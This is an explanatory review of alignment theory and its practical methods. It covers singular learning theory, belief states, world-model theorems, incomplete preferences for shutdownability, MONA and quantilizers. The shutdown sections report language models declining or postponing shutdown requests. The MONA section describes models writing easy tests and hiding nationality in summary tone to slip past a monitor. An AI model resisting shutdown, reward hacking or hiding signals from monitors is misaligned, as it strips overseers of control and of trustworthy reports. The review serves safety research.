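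The formula also describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks with gradient descent, which adjusts one set of parameters step by step. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work on small networks in which both kinds of learning jumped between solutions. They say the general connection between the two is not yet understood.

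### Stages of training

Nobody knows how to calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it from the settings around the trained parameters $w^*$. This local version is the subject of *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]-\ell(w^*)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the average runs over settings $w$ that a random walk visits. The walk starts at $w^*$ and takes noisy steps, while two forces hold it back: a pull towards lower loss, whose strength depends on $\beta$, and a pull towards the starting point. If many directions are flat, the walk can wander without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low.

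Hoogland and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of two small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in what the model could do:

| Training steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
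| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or more tokens, and how to use a token's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | To keep track of the token before each token |
| 8,500–17,000 | To find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what came next |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

So a single number, calculated without any knowledge of what the model was learning, was enough to identify most of the important changes. But $\lambda$ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which the standard picture of simple solutions giving way to complex ones does not explain. The match in timing also doesn't establish that the geometry caused the changes.

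The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. Late in training, its estimated $\lambda$ fell sharply. Over the same period, its predictions kept improving for typical inputs but got worse for unusually large ones. An engineer who watched only the average loss would have missed this. A warning like the fall in $\lambda$ would be useful for safety, because developers worry most about behaviour in situations that training did not cover.

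### Larger models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended the estimates to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released saved copies from throughout training. They first proved that, for an efficient code, the length needed to describe a solution precisely enough grows as $\lambda\log n$. A model with a higher $\lambda$ should therefore be harder to compress. They then stored the models' parameters with fewer and fewer bits until the loss rose by a set amount. Over much of training, the number of bits a model needed rose roughly linearly with its estimated $\lambda$. This is a valuable check on the estimates because the true values of $\lambda$ are unknown.

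Ji and colleagues are less confident about estimates at this scale. They found that with the usual settings, the random walk moves each weight by several times its own size, so it measures models whose predictions differ from those of the trained one. With a strong enough pull towards the starting point, the estimate depends mostly on that pull and hardly on the loss.

Their own experiment, from November 2026, used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that had partly learned to match brackets. They identified the components responsible by changing or removing each one's output, then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training. Changes in how steeply the loss rose around a component correlated with changes in how much the component mattered (median correlation 0.51). However, most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, and steepness is an older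 and simpler measure than $\lambda$. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to $\lambda$, was more informative about individual components but did not track the growth of components already doing the task. It is therefore still unclear how much SLT adds to simpler measures in large models.

The largest model that Ji and colleagues list in their review of SLT methods has 9 billion parameters. GLM-5 is about 80 times larger.

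The 9-billion-parameter model is also the closest SLT has come to preferences. It is a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and such models tend to favour long and elaborately formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, corrected this by changing how much each training example counted. They again sampled parameter settings near the trained ones. If settings that do well on a particular example also tend to do well on a test, then giving that example more weight should improve the test score. In symbols, the effect of an example with loss $\ell$ on a test loss $\phi$ is

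$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell-L\big]$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all the examples. Wang and colleagues calculated this for every example, worked backwards to the weights that would produce the change they wanted, and trained the model again.

On test questions where the worse answer was longer or fancier, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Where length or style favored the better answer, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. As a side effect, accuracy collapsed on questions that sound sensitive but that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this collapse to a small class of training examples.

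This is real control over what a reward model favours, which in turn shapes the assistant that developers train with it. But Wang and colleagues knew which bias they wanted to remove and had a benchmark that measured it. They did not learn from SLT what the model favoured, and there would be no benchmark for an unknown goal.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) brings the theory closer to agents by replacing loss with regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. It predicts that training will move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Regret measures how well an agent does the task its developers set, and a network can do well for many reasons. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute asks whether $\lambda$ can predict sudden changes in a model's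 honesty, and whether training has distinct phases in which networks acquire different internal objectives. The institute says it knows of no prior work on the second question.

### Belief states

Another approach is to start from the data and work out what a network must keep track of to predict them well. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction. They trained transformers on text from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and outputs a token at each move.

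In one of their examples, the process prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is. The probabilities that the observer gives to the hidden states form a belief state:

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
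|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen "1, 0" make the same prediction about the next digit, but they should not treat what follows in the same way. If the next digit is a 1, the observer who had seen "1, 0" knows that a random digit comes next, and the other observer does not. A good predictor must therefore remember more than its current prediction. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after seeing token $x$ is

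$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while printing $x$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process with three hidden states and three tokens. An observer's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the beliefs that an observer could reach form an intricate fractal. The theory therefore predicted a specific shape that the researchers could look for inside a network trained only on strings of tokens.

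After training, they recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's final internal state for each input, and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the beliefs. The fractal appeared in that plane. It was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. When they fitted the regression on a fifth of the inputs, the fractal still appeared in the rest. The points collapsed to the centre of the triangle when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, so the fractal was not just an artefact of the regression.

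They also used a process that generates two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2=0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2=0.31$). In this case the beliefs were spread over several layers. The theory does not require networks to store beliefs in a form that linear regression can recover, and someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the same task without doing so. Only an experiment could have shown that trained transformers do store them this way.

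The networks were tiny, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addressed both points. The researchers gave six open language models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these processes, so they had to infer the rules from the sequence. Across 40 processes, chosen because the models could predict them well, linear regression recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers also overwrote the part of the internal state that held the belief. The models predicted about as well as before when given the correct belief, but much worse when given an unrelated one.

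*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that success on artificial sequences is not enough to show that models track beliefs in natural language, and proposes a test that hides a variable in realistic prose. Shai and colleagues had already pointed out that a full belief state for natural language would not fit inside a transformer. If a language model has a belief state, it must therefore be a compressed one, and the theory does not yet specify what information it will leave out.

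### Beliefs about agents

Some belief states concern other agents. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on records of two simulated agents responding to each other. The networks represented their beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of their internal state. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the network's prediction matched the new belief almost exactly, though not for every process they tried.

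Keeping the beliefs separate takes far fewer dimensions. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent has three possible actions, a single combined belief needs 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 3 + 9 − 2 = 10.

The "agents" here are machines with a memory that turn inputs into outputs, and they need not have goals. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process that produces two streams of data can be described as two such agents in a loop. Such a description always exists, as does Shah's utility function for a broken robot, so its existence doesn't show that agents are present. The saving in space is more informative, because only some descriptions provide it.

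A predictor could have perfectly accurate beliefs about an agent's goals without adopting them, just as a detective can predict a thief without wanting to steal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety proposal on this distinction. The proposal is to train a predictor on a fixed set of data, label people's statements as claims rather than facts, and never reward the predictor for what happens after it answers. The paper proves that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions. One is that dangerous predictors are rare among those the training could reach, which is a large part of what a sceptic would doubt. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have not yet specified a full method for labelling the data.

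Today's language models do not meet these conditions, because developers go on to train them on the results of their actions. Bengio and colleagues also warn that imitating human text may lead a model to imitate human drives. We cannot tell from the research on belief states whether this has happened, but that research has produced the clearest case in this field of a theory predicting an unexpected structure inside a trained network before anyone saw it.

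### World models

An agent needs to know what its own actions will do as well as what state the world is in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks must have this knowledge, however its developers trained it. They assume the following:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
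- Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$.
- The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent always does the same thing given the same history and the same goal.
- For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

A goal here is a series of subgoals, or a choice between several such series. For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

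Richens and colleagues then give a procedure for working out $P$ from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 30% of the time, and we want to learn this by watching a robot. We tell the robot to push the door 100 times, returning to it after each attempt. It can succeed in either of two ways: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The robot's actions reveal which it is aiming for. A perfect robot aims for "more than $r$" when $r$ is small and switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 30, so we can estimate the probability as 30/100.

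An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. The theorem limits the resulting error:

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth for goals of 100 steps, and within about 0.024 for goals of 1,000 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. But if $P$ is 0.01, the possible error at 100 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can meet the theorem's conditions and still be badly wrong about rare events, including many of the accidents that safety researchers worry about.

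The result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can perform perfectly without containing a recoverable model. To open a door, for example, it needs to know that pushing works more often than pulling, but not how often either works.

A simplified procedure was tested on an agent in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the average error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

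The obvious objection is that the assumptions do not hold in the real world, where a language-model agent sees only a small part of its surroundings, which keep changing and whose possible states nobody can list. Richens and colleagues say they do not know what an agent would have to learn about things it cannot see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) answers part of this objection by extending the result to partly observed worlds. It also requires less of the agent, because the proof uses only goals built from two different subgoals.

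The assumption about competence is equally important. If an agent reliably makes the right bet about how often a door will open, its bets indicate how often the door opens. The theorem makes this idea precise, but it does not show that the agent consults a model when it acts or uses one to plan.

Still, the assumption suits trained networks better than the axioms behind coherence theorems do. Testers can measure how often an agent succeeds, and the agent doesn't need consistent preferences. The conclusion is also about the real world, whereas we can assign a utility function even to a system that has learned nothing about the world.

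Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with two older ones:

| Procedure | What we start with | What we find |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Behaviour |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and behaviour | Goal |
| The world-model theorem | Goal and behaviour | World model |

In the theorem, the goal comes from the person giving the instructions. The theorem doesn't show what an agent would pursue if nobody instructed it, or whether it would keep following instructions. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring goals, but it can identify one fully only if we know the agent's optimal behaviour in several environments. The recovered model could still help with safety if people can extract an accurate one from a capable agent, because they can use it to predict the consequences of the agent's plans before letting it act.

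### Agents that model themselves

Unlike these results, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which describes the embedded version of AIXI, requires the agent to have a model of itself. Its agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, so they are uncertain about themselves in the same way as they are about everything else.

This can change what they do when they meet similar agents. Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its partner's choice as unrelated to its own will always do better by defecting. But if it runs nearly the same program as its partner and thinks there is a 90% chance that they will choose alike, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting.

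Copies of one language model often work together, so the situation is realistic. However, the framework's strongest results are for ideal agents that start from AIXI's prior, which no trained network can do. The agents also receive their rewards from outside, as AIXI does. The framework therefore offers a better account of how an agent could reason about itself and its copies, but not of what goals a network will learn in training.

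## Practical alignment methods that came from agent theory

In 2017, Daniel Dewey doubted the theory's usefulness partly because nobody seemed to have used a complete axiomatic description, such as AIXI, to fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support. He thought that if the theory was going to help with advanced AI, some of it should already help with existing systems, and that successful attempts to use it there would be most likely to change his mind.

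The best candidates since then do not fully meet this standard. Most start from one small piece of agent theory, not a complete description of an agent. But researchers have turned some of those pieces into training methods and experiments, so we can ask what the theory contributed to each.

### Shutdown and incomplete preferences

The clearest path from theorem to training method concerns switching an agent off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions:

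- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- A patient agent will pay costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

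An agent could avoid both preferences by being exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one. But if the long run became slightly better, the agent would prefer it and have a reason to resist shutdown.

An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley therefore looked for a condition that developers could train a useful agent to violate, and settled on completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Preferences here are purely behavioural, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

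Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is when it compares options. It chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

$$\sum_l u(X\mid l)>\sum_l u(Y\mid l)$$

where $u(X\mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the agent runs for length $l$. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips, and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on making early shutdown less likely:

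| Option | Clips if shutdown is early | Clips if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected clips | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 | 110 |
| Resist | 9 | 99 | 10% | 90 | 108 |

An expected utility maximizer resists shutdown because its expected utility is 90 if it resists and 55 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent instead compares sums, which are 110 for leaving the button alone and 108 for resisting, so it doesn't resist, even though its goal is just as bad. The proposal relies on resistance taking some effort or resources, because otherwise the sums would be equal and the rule would not forbid resisting.

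Standard reinforcement learning can produce an agent that always makes the same choice, so this proposal needs an unusual reward. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins in small grids containing a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns it

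$$r=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and $k$ is the number of lengths available. Dividing by $m$, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, removes the advantage of running longer.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, collecting everything earns 0.9 in another long run but about 1.11 in a short one. The agent would do well to alternate, but it cannot remember which length it chose last time, so its best policy is to pick each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues had already trained simple agents with this reward in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*.

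Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The networks scored about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how randomly they chose between lengths. They also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than networks trained on ordinary rewards did, by 11% with one training algorithm and 18% with another.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the test to two language models with 8 billion parameters. In training, the models chose between runs of fixed lengths. In the test they faced a new kind of choice, in which they could accept a lower score at every length in exchange for a better chance of running longer:

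| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before | After | Prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

When influencing shutdown carried no penalty, the trained Qwen model was nearly indifferent to doing so, as the theory predicts. The trained Llama model tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length, so it had learned a cruder rule.

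In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to both the theorems and the method. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm or because the agent cares about what people want. Showing that shutdown is a catastrophic problem would require assuming that an agent disregards even emphatic requests.

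However, caring about the right things may not be enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI with exactly the same payoffs as a rational human may still avoid shutdown if the two cannot observe everything relevant.

Thorstad also objects that the method makes agents less useful. An agent with no preference between lengths will choose at random between a run of two steps and one of five, no matter how many more coins the longer run offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness omits this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length. Thornley argues that such agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

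It is also unclear how much the method would help with the resistance that testers see in current models. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. They also ran tests without this check, and tests in which they hid a fake request in a file the model was reading. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

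| Model | Did not comply, with a check | Did not comply, without a check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

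When models could check whether a shutdown request was genuine, the most common reason they gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious (39% of cases), followed by putting the task first (22%). An agent that does not care how long it runs could still ignore a message it believes is fake. Incomplete preferences seem more relevant to cases like that of Kimi K3, which once confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed shutdown because it had not yet submitted its work.

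Without the theorems, an engineer would have had little reason to reward an agent for choosing at random how long to run. But the evidence so far comes from small models studied by academics and independent researchers, not from a frontier laboratory.

### Incentives and short horizons

Agent theorists also study which things an agent could gain from controlling. They draw a diagram of how the agent's actions, its rewards and the world affect one another. The agent has an incentive to control something in the diagram if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly.

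Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this analysis to address reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it favours the action that maximizes

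$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct. The program then earns 1 point if the tests were easy and 0.6 if they were thorough. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so the model has no incentive to favour easy tests.

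Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones. They then compared the two kinds of training on three tasks:

- In the programming task, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash learned under ordinary training to write easy tests. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests it had not seen.
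- In a loan task, the model had to summarize an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary. The right decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.
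- In a grid, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and scored with both. The MONA agent did not.

A monitor checked the loan summaries for mentions of nationality, and both models almost never triggered it. The monitor therefore could not have revealed the difference between them.

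The overseer must judge the plan, not its results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on how well a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The trained model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned. The incentive diagram shows the cause, which is that the later outcome affects the reward again.

MONA does not prevent a model from cheating in a single step, for example by telling users what they want to hear, or from persuading the overseer that a bad plan is good. It also rules out good strategies that people cannot recognize beforehand, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts. The theorem covers only what training rewards, so a model might still pursue a long-term goal that it acquired in some other way.

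The theory was helpful here but probably not essential. The proof is short once the diagram exists, and Paul Christiano had proposed training agents on approval instead of outcomes in 2014. Someone could have arrived at MONA by noticing that an agent that doesn't optimize for later rewards gains nothing by arranging them. The method comes from a frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, but Farquhar and colleagues advised against training today's systems with it because they thought the present risks were too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

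### Quantilizers and regularized training

The proxy problem has also led to a formal method. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed an agent that deliberately optimizes less, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution $P$ over actions, such as the actions a cautious person might take. It then ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$:

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}P(a)/q&\text{if }a\text{ is in the top fraction }q\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

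Ties at the cut-off need separate treatment. The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* divides the remaining probability among the tied options in proportion to $P$.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $P$, so the expected harm can grow by at most the same factor. If the base distribution has an expected harm of $c$ and we can accept a harm of $r$, we can set $q=c/r$. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the highest estimated utility is a disguised disaster:

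| Rule | Average rank by estimated utility | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any plan | 50th percentile | 0.1% |
| Pick from the top 10% | 95th percentile | 1% |
| Pick from the top 1% | Between the 99th and 100th | 10% |
| Pick the best | The top plan | 100% |

Demski and Garrabrant find it appealing that this makes a class of actions safe without requiring us to trust any particular action in it, but they ask how anyone would estimate $c$ or choose $r$. The risk also adds up over repeated choices, so an agent that takes an independent 1% risk of disaster 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilizers to agents whose reward signal is unreliable, but left open how an agent could set its own threshold.

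A more practical approach is to let training optimize freely but charge it for departing from a trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), suppose that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy encounters. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. To prevent it, they maximize

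$$J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}})-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $J$ is the proxy reward that policy $\pi$ earns, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The last term measures how far the policy's visits to situations and actions, $\mu_\pi$, depart from those of the reference policy.

We can split the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a part unrelated to it. A policy can raise the unrelated part only by departing from the reference policy, and the penalty is the most it could gain by doing so. Any proxy gain beyond the penalty must come from true reward. For example, let $r$ be 0.8 and measure both rewards in standard deviations. If a policy gains 1.8 on the proxy with a $\chi^2$ of 4, the penalty is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the true reward must rise by at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75. If it gains 2.2 with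 a $\chi^2$ of 16, the penalty is 2.4, and the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise.

A quantilizer choosing a single action has a $\chi^2$ of $1/q-1$, which is 9 for the top 10% and 99 for the top 1%. The two methods therefore limit the same kind of departure, one with a fixed cut-off and the other with a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the penalty for a given departure is larger when the proxy is less reliable.

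Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in several environments where reward hacking was known to occur, and it improved true reward in all of them. The standard method penalizes changes in the probability of each action, not in where those actions lead. In some environments, the researchers found it difficult to tune that penalty so that it prevented hacking but still allowed real improvement.

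It is hard to credit quantilizers with this success, because developers already commonly penalize a language model during fine-tuning for changing its outputs too much, and the new penalty improves on that practice using ordinary statistics. Quantilizers give a simple explanation of why staying close to familiar behaviour is safer. Both methods need a reference policy that is already safe, and neither can produce one.

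### Goal misgeneralization

Thornley cites Hubinger and colleagues' paper on learned optimization and two papers from 2022 as reasons to think agents can learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards.

In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. The maze network that sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese comes from the same research.

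Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing points.

These experiments confirm that a network can keep its abilities in a new situation while pursuing something its developers did not intend. But they do not show that either network was an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because a habit of running right or following a partner would have the same effect. The theory gave researchers a reason to look for such failures and words to describe them. Developers can make these failures less likely by moving the coin around during training, a standard machine learning practice that does not require a theory of agents.

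The experiments can also be used to check a theorem that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published in 2023, which builds on Turner and colleagues' method of counting reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour on the training data. They swapped rewards among states that training never reached and concluded that a patient agent will probably avoid shutdown in some new situations.

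Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. The game-playing agents support this, because they learned a simple rule that had worked before rather than a random goal among all those that fit their training.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a disinterested predictor is the most theoretical of these cases. It trains a network to approximate the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data. In effect, it keeps an ideal agent's beliefs but leaves out its goals and planning. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate whether giving an answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

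Even a network trained on this honest objective might turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that at any point in training

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\cdot R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

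The inequality is little more than arithmetic, so the argument depends on whether $R$ and $C$ are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because the harms they consider would require a predictor to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way. They argue that $C$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers.

They express this second idea as a symmetry. If two sets of future events are interchangeable given everything known beforehand, training must not favour a predictor for bringing about one rather than the other. For example, a number might start at zero and move up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictor's published forecasts. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5 when the number was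 below zero. It could still hold the number at zero, since zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, people who misuse an honest predictor, or agents that developers build on top of one. It also measures danger by what the ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, so a hazard that the data do not reveal could go unnoticed.

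This proposal could not exist without the theory. It comes closer than the others to the complete description Dewey had in mind, because it defines exactly what the system should believe. But Bengio and colleagues do not yet have a finished training method, so they cannot yet show that such a description fixes a problem in a real system.

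## How expected difficulty and capability jumps change the value of the theory

Researchers can agree on what agent theory has contributed so far and still disagree about whether it deserves more work, because they expect AI to develop in different ways. We can see how by writing the value of the theory as a product:

$$V=F\times A\times T\times G$$

$F$ is the chance that trial and error fails, meaning that developers who keep testing their systems and fixing what goes wrong still end up with a dangerous one. $A$ is the chance that the theory applies to the systems they build, $T$ is the chance that it is ready in time, and $G$ is the chance that it then adds something significant to other safety work. Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions holding. Nobody can measure these numbers, but the product helps to show which belief a disagreement depends on.

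### Dewey's credences

When Daniel Dewey assessed MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design in 2017, he put the chance that it would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. He thought an axiomatic description might be too demanding to use in any practical system, or might rely on the wrong concepts. For example, someone might describe a neural network as an approximation to an ideal predictor without learning anything about how the network could fail.

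Dewey also noted that few AI researchers championed the work. Given these doubts, he thought there was about a 20% chance that mature work would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other research into account. He was about 75% confident that training systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of was more promising, and if that succeeded, the theory would have less to add.

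The 75% was Dewey's confidence that the other research looked better, not the chance that it would succeed, so we can't multiply 20% by the remaining 25% to get 5%.

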